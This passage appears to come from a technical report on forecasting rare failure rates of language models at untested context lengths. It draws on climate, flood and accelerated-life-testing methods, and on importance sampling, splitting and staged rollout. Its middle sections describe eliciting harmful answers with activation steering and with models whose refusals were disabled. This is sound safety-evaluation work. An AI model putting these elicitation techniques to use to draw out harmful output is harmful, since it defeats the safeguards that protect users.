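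A rate counted as robust if it was at least five times its standard error. Averaging 35 independent runs divides the standard error by √35, or about six, so a rate that barely passes with all the runs is less than one single-run standard error from zero. Even a robust rate can give a wide range of forecasts. If r is 7% with a standard error of 1.4%, four degrees of warming would increase extreme rainfall by 18% to 45%, taking two standard errors either side of r.

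The probability of an extreme event is harder to extrapolate than its size. Philip and colleagues used climate models to estimate how the 2021 heatwave would change if the world warmed by another 0.8 °C. A heatwave as rare as that one would be 0.8 to 1.7 °C hotter, and one as hot would become at least 3 times as likely, with a best estimate of 175 times. A once-in-1,000-years heatwave would then recur about every six years on the best estimate, but about every 330 years at the lower limit.

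### The dispute over stationary flood models

Engineers who design flood defenses have traditionally assumed *stationarity*, meaning that past and future floods come from the same distribution. *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding* notes that current estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all rely on this assumption. British practice routinely makes an exception only for mean sea level. If the assumption is wrong, the estimates may be biased and the defenses badly designed.

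A river record can show a trend even when the underlying process isn't changing, because wet years tend to cluster and a cluster may fall near one end of the record. Many hydrologists have argued for models that change over time. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2014) traces this view to climate projections and to the upward or downward trends that appear as river records get longer.

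Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, argue that adding trends to a model introduces uncertainty about its form and parameters, on top of the uncertainty from a short sample. With both included, the more complex model may be no better than a stationary one. For practical design, they recommend keeping stationary models, provided that the stated uncertainty allows for persistence from year to year.

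A simple case shows when this advice reduces error. Suppose yearly flood peaks scatter independently around a straight line. Ignoring the trend produces an error equal to the true slope times the number of years between the middle of the record and the forecast date. Estimating the trend produces a random error, typically the slope's standard error times the same number of years. The stationary forecast therefore has the smaller mean squared error at any forecast date if the true slope is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. With 50 years of data, this is true when the trend moves the peaks over the whole record by less than about half the standard deviation of the scatter.

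If risk is rising, though, the simpler, stationary model underestimates it on average, even when its typical error is smaller than that of a model that allows for a trend.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, propose a rule for choosing between stationary and non-stationary models. If hydrologists know how a cause of flooding has changed, such as how much of a river basin has become urban, that information reduces uncertainty and justifies a non-stationary model. If they don't, they should treat the cause as random and keep the model stationary. The developer knows the exact length of every prompt, so context length counts as a known change in conditions. The developer still needs other evidence to estimate how a context of 256,000 tokens affects the failure tail.

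### Running parts hot

Manufacturers can't wait decades to learn how long a component lasts. In *accelerated life testing*, engineers run parts at a higher temperature or stress than in normal use so that they fail sooner, then use the results to estimate how long the parts would last under normal conditions. Escobar and Meeker (2007) explain in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* that this requires extrapolating in both time and the stress variable, so fully parametric models are generally necessary.

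For temperature, the standard conversion is the Arrhenius formula. Many parts fail through a chemical or physical process that has to overcome an energy barrier, called the *activation energy* Eₐ. The rate of such a process is

rate = A · exp(−Eₐ/kT),

where A is a constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Dividing the rate in the test by the rate in use gives the *acceleration factor*:

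AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

For a test at 125 °C (398 K) and use at 55 °C (328 K), the exponent is 6.22 times the activation energy in eV:

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Time at 55 °C equivalent to 1,000 hours at 125 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV | about 78 | 9 years |
| 0.9 eV | about 270 | 31 years |

An error of 0.2 eV in the activation energy changes the predicted lifetime by a factor of about 3.5. Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at two temperatures, such as 125 and 150 °C, and comparing the average lifetimes. On the scale of 1/T, normal use at 55 °C is 3.6 times as far from the 125 °C test as the two tests are from each other. Even if 100 parts fail at each temperature and lifetimes are exponentially distributed, the 95% interval for the average life at 55 °C runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate.

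The formula also determines how to extrapolate, which two test results alone can't do. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, parts last 3.3 times as long at 125 °C as at 150 °C. A line that makes the logarithm of lifetime proportional to temperature instead of 1/T can pass through the same two results, but it gives an acceleration factor of 29 instead of 78. Engineers choose 1/T because of what they know about reaction rates.

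If heat speeds up aging equally in every part, the same factor applies to the whole distribution of lifetimes. The time by which one part in 1,000 has failed is then also 78 times longer at 55 °C, so a formula for typical parts covers the earliest failures. Parts with a rare manufacturing defect may have a different activation energy, in which case the formula doesn't cover the earliest failures.

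### Failures that the hot test misses

The conversion assumes that parts fail for the same reason in the test and in use. Suppose 95% of failures at 125 °C come from a process with an activation energy of 0.9 eV, and 5% come from one with 0.3 eV. Cooling to 55 °C slows the 0.9 eV process by a factor of 270 but the 0.3 eV process by a factor of only 6.5. If both failure rates are constant over time, the 0.3 eV process causes about 69% of failures in normal use. An engineer who applied the factor of 270 to all failures would forecast about a third of the true failure rate.

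The engineer might never see the 0.3 eV process, which matters most, because a test that stopped after 20 failures would have a 36% chance of including none from it. Some failures may not occur in a hot test at all, such as corrosion that needs moisture, if the heat dries the part. Heat can also cause failures that never occur in normal use, such as a plastic case softening, which make the part look less reliable than it is.

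Prompts designed to provoke failures resemble a hot test, because a few hundred runs produce failures that are rare in ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues fitted lines relating failure rates on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts to those in real use, and these lines were a kind of acceleration factor. The resulting forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was far too low. The line was not based on a theory like that of reaction rates, which supports hot tests, and a model can stop failing on known hard prompts while still failing on others.

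### A known mechanism and a stable failure mode

Escobar and Meeker review many accelerated test models that engineers have used successfully. The Arrhenius conversion works when the failure mechanism is known, so that the formula has support from outside the test, and when the same kind of failure dominates at both temperatures. Engineers can check whether the kind of failure is the same by opening the failed parts. In climate science, physics supports the trend in typical extremes, but no comparable law fixes the shape of the tail, which is where the forecast for 2021 failed.

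No established mechanism explains how a language model's failure tail changes with context length, tools or model size. A constant hazard, the simplest candidate for length, did not fit the average accuracy that Hou and colleagues measured on repetitive tasks.

Testers can partly check whether the failure mode stays the same, because they can read the failed outputs and sort them by cause. In the record-counting test of Shan and colleagues, for example, most of Qwen3-32B's errors on the longest single-record texts came from outputs that hit the length limit. A forecaster who treated these as failures to find the record would have extended the wrong trend. But sorting failures can reveal a change in failure mode only at lengths where someone has run the model.

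## Testing an extrapolation before relying on it

Before relying on a forecast for 256,000 tokens, the developer can use an edge hold-out to check whether the same method would have predicted results they already have.

### The edge hold-out step by step

The developer first chooses the trends to compare, the lengths at which to cut the data and the way to score the forecasts. They should fix these choices before looking at the results for the longer lengths, as Williams and colleagues did by preregistering their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They then fit each trend to the data below the first cut, forecast the results at the withheld lengths, and compare the forecasts with the measurements. After repeating this at the other cuts, they take the trends that forecast well and refit them to all the data, because the outermost measurements are the most informative about untested lengths.

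In the earlier example, the scale of the tail was 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 at 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Each value had a standard error of 0.05 and took about 50,000 queries to measure. Two cuts are possible if each line needs at least two lengths:

| Lengths used for the fit | Length forecast | Forecast, line in log length | Forecast, line in length | Measured scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
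| 4,000 to 16,000 | 32,000 | 1.30 | 1.46 | 1.30 |
| 4,000 and 8,000 | 16,000 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 4,000 and 8,000 | 32,000 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1.30 |

With the threshold and failure level from that example, the scale measured at 32,000 tokens corresponds to 4.6 failures per million queries. Extrapolating linearly in length gives a forecast of 11 per million from the first cut and 28 from the second.

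These misses are only 1.1 and 0.9 standard errors, so the developer still can't reject the line in length. Moving the cut inward tests a longer extrapolation, but the noise in the forecast grows faster than the miss. The developer would need about 600,000 queries in total, three times as many, for the miss at the first cut to reach two standard errors.

The developer also has to test the forecast at a level of risk they can measure. With 50,000 queries at 32,000 tokens, they can check a forecast of Q(1,000) but not of Q(1,000,000). If the shape of the tail changes with context length, a trend that predicts Q(1,000) accurately can still be badly wrong about Q(1,000,000).

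If the developer compares 20 trends and keeps the one with the smallest hold-out error, that error is probably too low an estimate of the trend's true error, because the trend was chosen partly by luck. The developer can address this by keeping one outer length out of the comparison and using it only once, to test the chosen trend.

### Why random cross-validation doesn't test extrapolation

In ordinary cross-validation, the developer splits the queries at random into groups, for example five, fits the model to four of them and predicts the fifth. Every group contains queries of every tested length, so the model only predicts failures at lengths it was fitted to. A table of the measured failure rates at the four lengths would do very well on this test, even though it contains no forecast for 256,000 tokens.

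Withholding one whole length at a time is a harder test, but a formula tested on a middle length has still been fitted to both shorter and longer texts. When Shan and colleagues instead withheld all the longest texts, their best formula's error for Qwen3-32B nearly tripled.

### Why one doubling says little about three

Suppose the logarithm of the failure rate curves slightly upward, so that each doubling of context length adds δ more than the doubling before it. A straight line through the last two measured points is too low by δ after one doubling, 3δ after two and 6δ after three. A forecast that is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one doubling is therefore too low by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11, after three.

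The developer would probably count the first of these forecasts as a success. With 20 failures at each length, one standard error in the comparison is a factor of about 1.7, so chance could easily explain a miss by a factor of 1.5.

The target is three doublings beyond 32,000 tokens, but the longest jump in the table above is two doublings. The developer could test a jump of three by adding shorter prompts, which take little compute. With tests from 500 to 32,000 tokens, they could fit the trend up to 4,000 and forecast the result at 32,000. This helps only if short prompts fail for the same reasons as long ones. No hold-out test within the observed range can detect a break in the trend that starts beyond 32,000 tokens.

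### Local checks near the edge

A tail model can fit well overall and still fit badly at the longest tested contexts, where the extrapolation starts. *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (Mackay, Richards and Jonathan, June 2026) proposes ways to check the fit separately in each region of the covariate range.

Raw values from different regions aren't comparable, because an excess of 5 units over the threshold may be extreme at 4,000 tokens and less so at 32,000. The method therefore replaces each observation with q̂, the fitted model's probability of a higher value under the same conditions. If the model is right, the values of q̂ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every region, and −log q̂ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1.

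In a region with n observations, the k-th largest value of −log q̂ should then average

1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n.

The *standardised tail plot* shows the difference between this expected value and the actual one at each rank k, with one line per region. For the most extreme ranks, the random variation in this difference depends almost entirely on k and hardly at all on n, so regions with very different amounts of data can share one plot and one set of limits. The limits apply only if the model wasn't fitted to the plotted data, because a fitted model matches some of the random variation in its own data and so looks better than it is.

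Mackay and colleagues tested this on simulations of a floating wind turbine, modelling the tail of the tension in a mooring line with wind speed, wave height and wave period as covariates. They trained 2,000 neural-network models and examined three that had passed the overall tests. All three fitted badly under some conditions, which lay close to the boundary of the covariate range. A simpler model, which ignored wave period and allowed only smooth curves, fitted better locally and still fitted well overall.

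This is a reason to distrust a flexible trend near 32,000 tokens even if its overall fit is excellent. But the experiment tested only conditions inside the range used for training, so it shows how to find a bad fit near the edge of that range but doesn't show how a model performs beyond it.

A local check can also miss a bad fit when few exceedances lie near the edge. For the largest observation in a region, the 95% limits allow q̂ to range from about 1/(40n) to 3.7/n, a nearly 150-fold difference. With ten exceedances, the model could assign that observation a probability of either 0.25% or 31% and still pass the check.

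Suppose the extrapolation predicts a scale of 1.0 at 32,000 tokens, but the true scale is 1.3. With ten exceedances, the average excess would be less than one standard error from the prediction, so the fit would look fine. Yet the forecast would be 0.5 failures per million queries instead of 4.6. With 500 exceedances, the same mistake would put the average excess nearly seven standard errors from the prediction. The developer should therefore report the number of exceedances beside every local check.

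### Scoring forecasts of very small probabilities

The simplest score a developer can use to compare rival forecasts is the absolute error, |p − q|, where p is the forecast and q the true probability. It works badly for rare failures because small probabilities differ little in absolute terms. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a forecast of zero has an error of 0.0001 and a forecast of 1 in 1,000 has an error of 0.0009, so the forecast that failures are impossible scores nine times better.

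Taking logarithms fixes this, since |log p − log q| depends only on the factor by which the forecast is wrong. But the error is infinite when the forecast is zero, which happens, for example, when a fitted tail ends below the failure level. Replacing zero with an arbitrary small number makes the score depend on that number. The log error also treats a forecast that is ten times too low as no worse than one ten times too high.

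Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that addresses these problems, the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*:

loss = q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the forecast p is zero. The factor in front makes the same relative error cost about the same at any level of rarity. The exponent α sets the cost of underestimates, which is nearly equal to that of overestimates at α = 1.5 and higher when α is larger. For α = 2, the loss simplifies to

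r − 1 − ln r, with r = (q + ε)/(p + ε).

These are the scores when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and ε is one in 100 million:

| Forecast | Absolute error | Error in orders of magnitude | Loss, α = 1.5 | Loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0099 | 2 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009 | 1 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000099 | 2 | 16 | 93 |
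| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite | 196 | 9,991 |

The penalty for a forecast of zero is finite but depends on ε. At α = 2, making ε ten times larger cuts the penalty to about 990. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting ε to 0.01·q_min/m_max, where q_min is the smallest true probability in the comparison and m_max is the largest error factor that matters. The table follows this rule with m_max = 100. For audits of catastrophic risks, they suggest an α between 3 and 6 and allow extra weight for the rarest events.

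The loss also handles uncertainty about the failure rate better than the squared log error does. Suppose the developer thinks that the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The probability that the next run fails is the average of the two, about 1 in 2,000. With α = 2 and a negligible ε, reporting this average gives the lowest expected loss. With the squared log error, reporting 1 in 10,000 gives the lowest expected loss, which understates the risk by a factor of five.

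The choice of α can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating how often random inputs lead a small transformer to choose a particular token. With α = 1.5, their own method did best on two of three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, another method that tended to overestimate did better. The developer should therefore decide how heavily to penalize underestimates before seeing the scores. These models had only one to four layers, so the ranking may not hold for modern models.

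All these scores require the true probability, which the developer can only estimate. Even with 4.3 billion samples, the reference value for an event with a probability of one in a billion was based on about four occurrences, which gives a standard error of 48%. With so few failures, it is safer to score a forecast by the probability it gave to the observed count. A forecast rate of 1 in 10,000 gives five failures in 10,000 runs a probability of 0.3%, while a forecast of 5 in 10,000 gives the same count 18%. A forecast of exactly zero gives any failure a probability of zero, so a single failure refutes it.

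### When to measure at the new condition instead

If the trends that pass the hold-out test still differ too much to base the decision on, the developer should run the model at the new condition. The developer should also do this when the change has no scale to extrapolate along, such as adding a new tool, or when it crosses a known software limit.

About 3/p independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of probability p, by the same calculation as the rule of three. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 runs, or 7.7 billion input tokens at 256,000 tokens per run. Estimating the rate well takes more than one failure. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about a million runs.

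Choosing between rival trends can take far fewer queries. In the earlier example, telling the two trends in the scale apart took more than 100,000 queries at 16,000 tokens each, or over 1.6 billion tokens. At 256,000 tokens, the same trends predict scales of 1.6 and 3.7. About 2,000 queries at that length would give 20 exceedances, enough to pick the right trend with less than a 5% chance of error. Testing at the target would therefore take about 0.5 billion tokens, fewer than further testing inside the observed range. It would also show if neither trend was close.

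### Sampling rare outputs more efficiently

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by sampling from an altered model that fails more often. The tester weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, then adds up the weights and divides by the total number of samples. For example, if half of 500 outputs from the altered model are failures with an average weight of 0.0002, the original model's estimated failure rate is 0.5 × 0.0002, or 1 in 10,000.

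Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding a vector to the internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests and matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Such estimates matter because a model that refuses a request once may still answer it harmfully over many attempts. In direct sampling, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most predictable reply, but it answered 74.0% harmfully at least once in 10,000 random replies.

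The estimate may mislead if the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's failures. Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 runs, and 70% of these failures are of a kind that the altered model produces only once in 100,000 runs. A sample of 500 outputs from the altered model would miss this kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate would then typically be about three times too low. In the other 0.5% of cases, a single output with a huge weight would make the estimate about 140 times too high. The method is correct on average, but the developer would almost always see a low estimate with no sign of a problem.

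Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran into this danger with code-writing models. Reweighting worked well for short expressions, which could fail in only one way, but was sometimes far off for whole functions, which could fail in several ways that the altered model didn't always reproduce.

Their alternative uses versions of a model from before and after safety training. They reverse the training's changes to the token probabilities until failures become common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate its logarithm back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs about 1,000 labeled outputs to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. But it also extrapolates, along an artificial variable (how much of the training's change is reversed),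 so it needs the same kind of testing as a trend in context length.

Pernice and Aranguri used a similar method in a 2026 LessWrong post and reported needing about 30 times fewer samples. They mixed the token probabilities of Qwen3-4B with those of a version whose refusals had been disabled, then extended the trend from the mixtures to the original model. However, the figure of 30 applies to separating prompts that the model would answer harmfully at least once in 100,000 attempts from prompts that it never would, not to estimating a probability accurately. They tried the method on only one small model.

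*Splitting* samples only the original model and breaks a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. If a failure requires four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 given the steps before it, its probability is 1 in 10,000. The tester starts 1,000 outputs, copies the roughly 100 that reach the first step until there are 1,000 again, then continues from those copies and does the same at each later step. In the ideal case, these 4,000 partial runs estimate the failure probability with a relative standard error of about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 full runs to match that.

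*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to text. The method pauses a set of unfinished replies at intervals, groups them by how likely they seem to end in a failure, and continues more copies from the groups where failure seems more likely. Each copy carries a share of its group's probability, so the estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups. But if some failures start from replies that look harmless, the method will make few copies of those replies, and a typical estimate will again be too low.

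These methods estimate the tail of outputs for given prompts, not the tail across prompts. Even with accurate elicitation probabilities for 1,000 prompts of 256,000 tokens, the developer would still need depth extrapolation to estimate the worst prompt in a million. An estimate for one prompt also doesn't carry over to similar ones. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording could change a prompt's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

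### Extending the range in stages

In *staged expansion*, the developer extends the condition by a small factor, compares the result with a forecast made beforehand, and refits the trend before extending it further. The developer stops if the forecast fails.

Here is a schedule from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens in three doublings. The developer uses the line in log length and runs 20,000 queries at each stage, which gives about 200 exceedances. A stage passes if the measured scale falls inside the 95% range of the forecast, which allows for uncertainty in both the line and the new measurement. The measured values are invented:

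| Context length | Forecast scale | 95% range | Measured scale | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 1.40 | 1.17 to 1.63 | 1.45 | refit and continue |
| 128,000 | 1.52 | 1.27 to 1.77 | 1.55 | refit and continue |
| 256,000 | 1.63 | 1.36 to 1.90 | 2.10 | stop |

The forecast held for two doublings of context length but failed at the third, to 256,000 tokens, where the forecast rate was 22 failures per million queries and the measured rate was 86. The developer would keep the limit for users at 128,000 tokens, read the failed outputs to see whether a new kind of failure had appeared, and perhaps add a test at about 180,000 tokens to find where the trend changed. The developer's report should list direct measurements separately from forecasts, as Singh and Singh propose for repeated attempts.

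A pass can be weak evidence if the range is wide. At 64,000 tokens, the range from 1.17 to 1.63 covers 2 to 22 failures per million. If the line in length were correct, the scale would be about 1.64, and the stage would still pass almost half the time. The developer should therefore work out before each stage which errors it could detect, and run more queries if a dangerous error would probably go undetected. Adding stages also raises the chance of a false alarm. With three stages and 95% ranges, a correct trend has about a 14% chance of failing at least once.

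The schedule uses about 9 billion tokens, more than the 30,000 direct runs at 256,000 tokens would use. If the tests are harmless and the developer can afford them, testing directly at the target is simpler. Staging is more useful when running the model at the new condition is risky, such as when an agent acts on the live internet or when the test is a limited release to real users. A failure at 64,000 tokens would stop the expansion before anyone used the model at 256,000.
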